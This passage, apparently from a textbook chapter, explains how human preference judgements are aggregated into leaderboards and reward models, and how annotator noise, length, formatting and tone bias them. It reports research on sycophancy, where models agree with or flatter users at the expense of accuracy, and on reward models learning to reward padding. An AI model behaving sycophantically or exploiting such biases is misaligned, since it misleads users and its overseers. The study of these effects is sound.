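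### Choosing pairs that tell the most

Comparisons are more informative when the two models are closely matched. The term *p*(1 − *p*) in the standard error is 0.25 when the models are evenly matched and 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time. Measuring the score gap to the same precision in the second case takes almost three times as many comparisons, because most of the results are predictable.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule for choosing which models to compare, favouring the pairs whose next vote is expected to shrink the confidence intervals most. In a simulation based on real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. The reduction was much smaller when the goal was one score per model, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. Fitting all the scores together already uses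 indirect evidence from every pair, which may be why better pairing adds little. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) mainly studies how few votes it takes to change the top ranks, but it also reports that choosing pairs by their estimated effect on the fit reduces uncertainty faster than Arena's rule.

Uneven sampling can distort the scores because the pairs that meet most often have the most influence on the fit. To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, by April 2026 the site mostly sampled public models evenly, with extra votes for new and leading ones, and still applied a correction. A model needed at least 1,000 votes to be listed. With evenly matched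 opponents whose scores are well established, 1,000 votes give an interval of about plus or minus 22 points.

### What to do with ties

The basic formula doesn't account for ties, yet they make up roughly 30–40% of votes in the three Arena datasets that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined. Arena's 2023 method counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a test of visual creativity, instead excludes ties from its main fit.

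How ties are counted affects the size of a model's lead. Suppose a model has 60 wins, 40 losses and 50 ties against another. Leaving out the ties gives it a lead of 70 points, while counting them as half-wins gives it 85 wins out of 150 and a lead of about 47. The order of the models usually stays the same. When *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) removed ties, the rankings on three public datasets did not change, and only two pairs swapped places in a separate ranking of 45 models.

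Statisticians have also extended the formula to predict ties. In Davidson's 1970 version, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are proportional to exp(d/2), exp(−d/2) and ν, where d is the difference in scores and ν is a tie parameter fitted to the data. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) points out that ties become more likely in this model as the scores get closer.

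Tang and colleagues found little sign in Arena votes that ties are more common between evenly matched models. Ties were slightly rarer between the most unequal models, but otherwise the gap in ratings made almost no difference. The prompt mattered more. Ties were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, probably because both models gave the same correct answer. A tie on 17 times 24 is little evidence of which model writes better condolence letters. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after ties, each of four rating systems became 0.5% to 3.0% more accurate on average at predicting later votes, including ties.

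### From fixed scores to a reward model

A leaderboard can keep a list of scores because it has a limited number of models, each with many votes. Nobody could keep such a list for every possible condolence letter. A reward model replaces the fixed score sᵢ with a learned function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y. The rest of the formula stays the same:

P(y_chosen beats y_rejected) = σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

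The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output one number instead of text. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the recorded choices:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

This loss is the negative of the log-likelihood from the leaderboard fit, so minimising it maximises the likelihood. Suppose an annotator chose the warmer letter. If the reward model scores both letters equally, the predicted chance of that choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the warmer letter 2 points higher, the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the warmer letter 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training corrects the score difference more than seven times as strongly as when the warmer letter is 2 points ahead.

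The reward model scores every letter with the same parameters, so what it learns from one pair can affect its predictions for responses outside its training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), covered later, applies almost the same loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt wouldn't change the loss, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for prompts that Meta's character chatbots handled badly. Low average reward didn't reliably identify these prompts, because the scores often reflected response length or the number of turns in the conversation.

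### Pointwise and pairwise reward models

The model r(x, y) is pointwise: it scores each response without seeing the alternative. A pairwise reward model reads the prompt and both responses together and estimates the chance that the first is better. Nie and colleagues trained both kinds from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For the pairwise version, they randomly put the preferred response first or second, so the model could not identify it from position alone.

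On items where three annotators had agreed, the pairwise models, which took both responses as input, chose correctly 72–73% of the time. That was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than the pointwise models trained on the same data. Direct comparison may make it easier to detect that only one letter mentions the funeral.

Meta nevertheless used the pointwise model's scores for reinforcement learning. Scoring eight responses to a prompt takes eight runs of a pointwise model, while comparing every pair takes 28 runs of a pairwise one. Pointwise scores also always rank the responses in a consistent order. Meta used the pairwise model as the second check mentioned earlier when it compared candidate versions.

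### When one scale is not enough

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number captures everything about an item that affects its chances of being preferred. If two drafts of a condolence letter differ only in one clumsy sentence, almost everyone would choose the draft without it. But each draft might win about half the time against a very different letter, because that choice is mostly a matter of taste. Those even results imply that the drafts have equal scores, so the model predicts that the better draft would beat the other 50% of the time, when the true figure might be 90%.

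*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. When two versions of one model were compared, the votes were as lopsided as the formula would predict if the score gap were 37% larger. A predicted win rate of 70% would then become 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a weaker effect in the same direction.

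Correcting for it hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, since about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the last one, because those two models are closely related. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the new one's win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents were still off by 2.5 points, however many votes the researchers added. Other extensions of the formula add features such as response length, as in the style adjustments covered later.

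### Votes and judges that are not interchangeable

Multiplying the probabilities of separate outcomes assumes that the votes are independent. Suppose the 100 comparisons came from ten people who each judged ten pairs and favoured the same model all ten times. There would be only ten independent opinions, and the true interval would be about plus or minus 220 points instead of 70.

Bakshi and colleagues found that results in the large Arena dataset varied 1.71 times as much as the formula predicts for independent votes. If dependence caused all of that excess, the usual intervals would need to be about 30% wider, but some of it may come from the formula fitting badly. One remedy is to resample groups of related votes together. *AmbiHTMLBench* has many comparisons based on the same page, so its bootstrap resamples whole pages with all their comparisons.

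The formula also does not distinguish between annotators. A 60% win rate could mean that every annotator slightly prefers the plain letter, or that 60% of them always prefer it and 40% always prefer the warm one. Both cases give the same 70-point lead. In the second case, a company that trained only towards the higher score would consistently give 40% of people the letter they like less.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* weights judges differently when it fits the scores. This helps when a judge is guessing, but it could also reduce the influence of a consistent judge with unusual taste. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) instead changes how the ranking represents disagreement. Roughly, a ranking fails its test if a sizeable group of users would prefer some model left off a short list of the top-ranked models to every model on it. In simulations based on Arena data, the Bradley-Terry ranking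 failed this test for some list lengths, while the paper's own rankings passed for all of them.

### Preference cycles

Scores put items in order, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. But a group may prefer A to B and B to C, yet not prefer A to C. Suppose three people rank three condolence letters, where A is short and plain, B is warm, and C offers practical help.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
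|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each letter beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the group's form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three letters the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either letter winning in each pair, when the preferred letter actually gets 67% of the votes. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the fit's confidence intervals but leave its predictions wrong.

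Cycles can arise whenever options are compared by several standards. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters and found cycles among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's inconsistent choices may come from mixing several consistent orderings. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that an AI judge's choices generally formed cycles more often when the competing models were closer in quality.

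Cycles seem to matter little among whole models on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues tested a method that allows cycles, and it improved predictions of unseen votes by at most about 0.02%. Averaging over many users and prompts probably cancels out most cycles.

That result doesn't settle the question for reward models, which compare individual responses to the same prompt. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about how people's preferences vary, any three responses have at least a fixed positive probability of forming a cycle. With enough responses to one prompt, at least one cycle is almost certain. A pointwise reward model cannot represent a cycle. A pairwise model can, but the developer still has to decide what the language model should write when every letter loses to another. The developer could aim for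 a mixture of responses that no single alternative beats more than half the time. For the three voters above, that would mean writing each kind of letter a third of the time.

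## Whether a judgement records a real and stable preference

Each of the three voters in that example had a clear ranking of the letters, but real annotators may not. Someone paid to choose between two letters will pick one even if they have no view, and a reward model trains on that choice just as it would on a real preference.

### Four reasons why judgements differ

Suppose two annotators compare the short, plain letter with the longer, warmer one and disagree. One of them may have been careless and missed that the warm letter names the wrong relative. They may have read the question differently, with one judging the prose and the other how comforting the letter would be. They may want different things, since some people find warmth from a colleague intrusive. Or one of them may have no settled preference and might choose the other letter tomorrow.

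| Reason | What would reveal it | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The annotator misses obvious faults, or withdraws the choice when asked to explain it | Discard the judgement |
| Unclear criteria | Each annotator is consistent, but they explain "better" differently | Rewrite the guidelines |
| Different tastes or values | Each annotator is consistent, and they understand the question in the same way | Keep both answers |
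| No settled preference | The choice changes when the same pair comes back | Give the judgement less weight, or offer "no preference" as an answer |

*VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate carelessness from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 sentence pairs, and wrote 1,933 explanations of their labels. They then checked their own and one another's labels and explanations. The checks removed many labels as errors, but the sentence pairs still averaged 1.50 different labels after self-checking and 1.28 after peer-checking. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed the same data and found that particular pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other's labels, which random slips wouldn't produce.

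Preference data seem to be similar. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite research on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Xu and colleagues call the legitimate disagreement "human label variation".

### Agreement rates and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 pairs of letters.

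| | Ben chooses plain | Ben chooses warm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses plain | 20 | 15 |
| Ana chooses warm | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 70 pairs, a rate of 70%. But each of them chooses the plain letter 35% of the time, so they would often agree even if their choices were unrelated. Both would choose plain in 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of pairs and warm in 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25%, which makes 54.5% in total. Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

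κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.34

Kappa becomes uninformative when nearly all the answers are the same. In a quality check for *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use remembered preferences, one annotator approved all 200 items and the other approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and can handle more than two annotators. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.47 for five people who judged 120 pairs of responses, which suggests only moderate agreement. However, in 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a response, so they differed over whether there was a difference worth mentioning rather than over which response was better. When two annotators both picked a response, their average kappa was 0.68.

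Higher agreement doesn't always mean better data. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, three annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. All three were native Chinese-speaking PhD students with research interests in computer science, so they may have agreed partly because they were alike. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* started with six annotators and dropped the one who agreed least with the others. That person may have been careless or may just have had unusual taste.

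### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question is a more direct test of whether someone has a settled preference. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, but they may still have had fairly strong preferences. A person who picks their favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Some participants may also have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the repeat rate spans at least the range from about 57% to 79%.

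People may not notice when their recorded choice is wrong. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when someone accepts, and sometimes defends, a choice they did not make. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice that researchers had swapped their preferences. An annotator's willingness to stand by a choice is therefore weak evidence that they had a preference. Reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change on standard tests.

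### A test of two public datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should ask whether annotations are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions varied almost randomly between interviews. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot, so describing the same outcome as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads to different choices.

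The evidence comes from two datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, many chosen because people disagree about them.

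Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, because 15 points was roughly one standard deviation of people's score changes. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

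They then narrowed the PRISM inconsistencies to 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They classified each case by reading it.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
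| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

PluriHarms compared annotators' ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of these comparisons the same annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but in 7.9% of those comparisons an annotator rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

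Ghafouri and colleagues examined whether inconsistent annotators affect the group's verdicts. For each person and each theme of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, they measured how much the person's ratings varied, then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. People with lower ratios, whom they consider more consistent, rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The paper reports that filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

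### How well the inferences hold up

The repeated "Hello" ratings are hard to explain as a stable preference. But the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only ratings that had already failed the consistency test. They also classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about its content, so it isn't surprising that they labelled all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The paper nevertheless treats this pattern as support for its categories.

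Some of the repeated ratings may have been made on the same occasion. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two responses from the same model together, and these can be identical. Several of the published examples seem to come from the middle of a conversation, including a reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, which scored 100 and 50. A person who sees two identical replies might score them differently because the task seems to call for a choice. The difference would then result from a fault in the task and would be weak evidence about whether the person had a preference.

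The wider counts have a different problem, because similar items don't always deserve similar ratings. Both the prompt and the response were identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM inconsistencies. The definitions in the paper's appendix imply that in about 106 of the 240 PluriHarms inconsistencies, someone gave a clearly higher rating to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful. The three reworded pairs give a fairer figure, with ratings differing by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons, but one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, perhaps because it mentioned "ignoring alarms", so many of them may have seen a real difference.

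The paper also states that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent. Pairing different models' replies to the same opening prompt would give roughly that count of pairs, and people are supposed to rate different replies differently.

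The link between consistency and harsher ratings could be partly a ceiling effect. The ratio measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts, not whether they would repeat a rating. Suppose a lenient annotator rates three prompts on one theme 60, 75 and 90, and a stricter annotator sees the same differences but considers everything 25 points worse. Because the scale stops at 100, the stricter annotator's ratings are 85, 100 and 100, with a third of the variance. The stricter annotator would then seem more consistent, and dividing by their overall variation corrects for this only partly if they rate milder themes well below the ceiling.

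The 18.6% figure needs similar caution. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the annotators reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Any two random groups of five would also produce some reversals, especially on prompts chosen for being contentious. The data show that the choice of annotators can change a verdict, but not that removing unstable annotators makes verdicts more accurate.

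### Objections to the argument

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues respond to is that statistical models can already allow for noisy annotators. They reply that a single noise term can't separate answers that contain no preference from answers that depend on wording, and the two need different remedies. They add that the errors lean towards leniency. This second point is weaker if the ceiling effect is real.

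The researchers answer the objection that annotators were not paying attention by pointing out that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompts. Still, someone can pass an attention check and lose concentration on the next item. The results also count against the idea that a few bad annotators caused the inconsistencies. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, and most people's ratings were more orderly within a theme than random grouping would produce.

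In a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to the $5,000 budget. The repeats would identify erratic annotators but not unclear criteria. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat, even if the developer meant "supportive".

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checkable rewards may make preference data less important, but they expect human judgements to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They do not settle how common these problems are or whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Many developers would say that noise averages out over enough judgements.

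### Noisy labels in training and in testing

Meta's experiment with three annotators per pair gives some support to that view. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on unanimous labels, on all the labels, or on one random label per pair, and tested each model against both unanimous and single labels.

| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
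|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

One random label per pair was probably enough for training because the preferences annotators share add up, while their mistakes largely cancel out unless they share those too. Nie and colleagues also warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement than judging engagement does.

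Because single labels hid most of the improvement in testing, Nie and colleagues conclude that having several reviewers is essential for measuring it.

Part of this result arises because unanimous pairs are easier to predict. Even the untrained models scored about eight points higher on them. But easiness alone doesn't explain why training produced a larger gain on those pairs. The single-label test also contains pairs on which annotators split two to one, where a randomly chosen label contradicts the majority a third of the time. If a model gets three percentage points better at predicting the majority on these split pairs, its measured accuracy on them rises by only one point.

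If 40% of pairs were unanimous and the reward model improved by four points on those and not at all on the rest, its gain on the single-label test would be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points, which random variation could easily hide. The pairwise models gained five to six points on unanimous pairs, and the same calculation gives roughly the 1.5 to 2.4 points they gained on single labels.

A larger single-label test might therefore have worked too, with about the same number of judgements. Detecting a gain of 1.6 points as reliably as a gain of 4 takes about six times as many items, but each unanimous item takes 7.5 judgements in this example, because three people judge every pair and only 40% of pairs get a unanimous verdict. A unanimous test also leaves out the pairs on which people disagree, and the choice between a plain letter and a warm one could well be among them.

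### Standards that rise over time

Even a careful judge with settled tastes may become harder to please. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote that both responses are bad instead of choosing a winner. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used this option to test whether voters' standards changed while the models stayed the same. They measured how the verdicts on each pair of fixed-version models changed over time, using 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

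The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-to-late 2023 and at least 50 from February 2024 onward. The share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

People's choices between the models changed much less. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in just over seven months, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The 95% interval for the change in the stronger model's share includes changes of up to 1.9 points in either direction. That share fell during the first months of the study period, which began in May 2023, but there were few votes then. The evidence for stable rankings therefore comes mainly from 2024.

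Voters seem to have become pickier. Among 24,508 voters whom the site could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter. Voters who started later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. But the site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people.

Chen and colleagues checked whether harder prompts, changes to the website or changes in how companies ran the models could explain the trend. The trend was positive in all 28 of their main analyses and statistically significant in 27. It was still 1.30 points a month when they looked only at easy, single-message English prompts. The voting record contains no prompt text, so they could not compare votes on identical prompts. They also cannot tell whether voters demanded more of a response or noticed more of its faults. Seeing a strong model in the previous vote did not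 make voters harsher, which suggests that any adjustment to better AI happens gradually.

Rising standards make absolute ratings hard to compare over time. Suppose annotators accept 80% of a model's condolence letters in January and 75% of its successor's in June. If standards rose as fast as they did on Arena, annotators in June would accept only about 71% of the old model's letters, so the successor would be an improvement despite its lower acceptance rate. Across Arena as a whole, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

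The remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the test and measure new ones against them. Of 18 frequently judged models, 17 seemed to get worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the trend found in other models' votes, the average decline fell to 0.19 points a month. They recommend reporting the raw figures as well, because users' needs may really have grown.

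Rising standards could also shrink the gaps between models on a Bradley-Terry leaderboard if it treats "both are bad" as a tie and counts ties as half-wins. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If the share of votes without a winner rises from 35% to 45%, its lead falls from about 76 points to 64, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

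### Individual labels, personal rankings and a single aggregate

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should publish each annotator's answers instead of one combined label. A reward model trained on combined labels can't distinguish a choice that everyone made from one that split the group. Individual answers also let later researchers look for patterns in the disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, education and experience of toxic content helped explain how people rated harm, and accounting for the individual annotator made ratings easier to predict. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took this approach further for open-ended requests by collecting 25 separate judgements of every response and every pair, enough to show whether opinion was divided or lukewarm.

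In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) also argue for personal rankings. They ranked the models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most people.

Sampling error is another possible explanation. The users averaged 59 prompts each, and the data covered 20 models, so each model would appear in about six of a typical user's comparisons. By the formula given earlier, six comparisons leave an uncertainty of roughly plus or minus 280 points, so even users with identical tastes would end up with very different rankings. The Elo and Bradley-Terry correlations also come from the same votes. If users' tastes had nothing in common with the overall ranking,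 the Elo correlation should also have been near zero, so the figure of 0.04 may result more from fitting Bradley-Terry scores to very few votes than from differences in taste.

There is some evidence that preferences are partly personal. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' Elo ratings from the topics and style of their prompts, with 35% less error than a prediction based on the average user. But they tested this on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction model, which probably makes the error look smaller than it would be for new users. A programmer and a novelist could also agree on every response and still need different models because they ask about different topics. A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether the rankings from the two halves match.

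*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested the stability of a group's preferences. It asked people where they preferred advertisements to appear in a chatbot's responses, then repeatedly split the data into random halves. The group preferences in the two halves agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. An aggregate preference can therefore be very stable even when individual answers are noisy, though it may not suit everyone.

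A company that offers everyone the same model must aggregate people's votes to choose which version to release, and it rarely has enough votes from one person to do anything else. It can still keep the individual labels at no extra cost, since annotators have already supplied them. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues a binding ruling by majority vote and records the dissenting opinions.

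## How length, style and agreeableness sway judgements

Judges can agree with one another, repeat their own choices and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose every annotator takes a long condolence letter as a sign of care, even when the second half only repeats the first. Their kappa would be high, and they would choose the same letters again three days later. Collecting more judgements wouldn't remove the bias they all share, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to reward padding.

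### Length

Scale AI runs a chat application that sometimes asks users to choose between two responses. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compares the responses' lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Most of the remaining votes were presumably ties.

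That is an extreme difference in length. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%. The preference for longer responses also varies between groups of judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that people favoured them most often in Hindi, picking the longer response as more relevant 85.6% of the time.

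None of these figures separates length from content, since a longer response may simply say more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses to separate the two. For length, they had a language model rewrite a response to each of 100 Chatbot Arena questions, adding words but no substance. The model then rewrote the wordy version concisely, so that both responses in the pair were its rewrites. Three people judged each pair. The researchers tested lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in the same way, but used different questions for flattery and vagueness.

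People slightly disfavoured the altered responses, with an average correlation of −0.12 between the five features and their choices, compared with +0.36 for a reward model trained on public preference data. This may mean that people reward long responses mostly for what usually comes with length, while a reward model learns to reward length itself. The human figures are imprecise because there were only 100 pairs for each feature.

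### Formatting

Compar:IA is a French government website where people vote between responses from two anonymous models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes, covering 116 models. They reconstructed the text on screen at each vote, counted its formatting elements and measured its language, then added these features to a Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how the odds of winning changed when a response had one standard deviation more bold text than the other response.

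| What else the fit accounts for, besides which models wrote the responses | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +27.0% |
| Headers, lists, emojis and code blocks | +19.0% |
| All of these, plus length and language | +11.0% |

The estimate shrinks because bold text, lists and length tend to occur together, so testing one feature alone also picks up the effects of the others. For two evenly matched models, 11% better odds would raise the win rate from 50% to 52.6%. A more varied vocabulary, which a voter can notice only by reading the response, was associated with a larger increase in the odds of 16.8%.

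Lists seem to appeal to people in their own right. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in 2,500 examples from a public training set, when only one of the two responses used a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The link between lists and human choices was even stronger in the rewritten pairs, where the list was meant to be the only difference.

How quickly a response appears on the screen can affect how people judge it. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared votes on identical texts that sometimes appeared gradually as the voter watched and sometimes appeared all at once from storage. Relative to the competing response, voters tagged the text shown all at once as "complete" 23 percentage points less often and as "superficial" 12 points more often. Scale AI similarly found that users favoured responses that took longer to load. People may associate a longer wait with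 more careful thought.

### Confident and cheerful tones

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice. They collected AI-written explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations, left some intact and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into the others. They then randomly assigned each explanation hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt") wording. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and answered whether it contained an error.

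The odds that readers reported an error were about 0.61 times as high with confident wording as with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error in neutral wording, about 38% would report it in confident wording. The estimate also covers intact explanations, so confidence may make readers less suspicious in general rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Confident wording had almost no effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a developer who asked only about trust would have missed its effect on error reporting.

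Models often give wrong answers without hedging, so a confident tone is not a reliable sign that an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged somewhat more on wrong answers, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. People do respond to hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), acceptance of an AI partner's wrong statements fell from 59% to 34% when researchers hedged only those statements. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty instead, acceptance fell by similar amounts on flagged errors and on correct statements, though neither drop was statistically significant.

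Voters also seem to like enthusiasm. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of responses on Chatbot Arena. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them. Emojis made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for tone, length and formatting, although a later section describes how they multiplied in Meta's character chatbots.

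### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In an early test, Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with a stated opinion, then asked a question on which the user's view was clear, and the models tended to echo that view. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that this tendency grew with model size. It adds that Sharma and colleagues later found a possible cause in existing preference data, where people were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's views. Many researchers came to see human preferences as the main source of sycophancy.

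However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. An AI judge first assessed whether each of the user's claims was valid, then rated the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human experts' on about 92% of test items. The researchers applied the judge to three preference datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022), Chatbot Arena's votes, and Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

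| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

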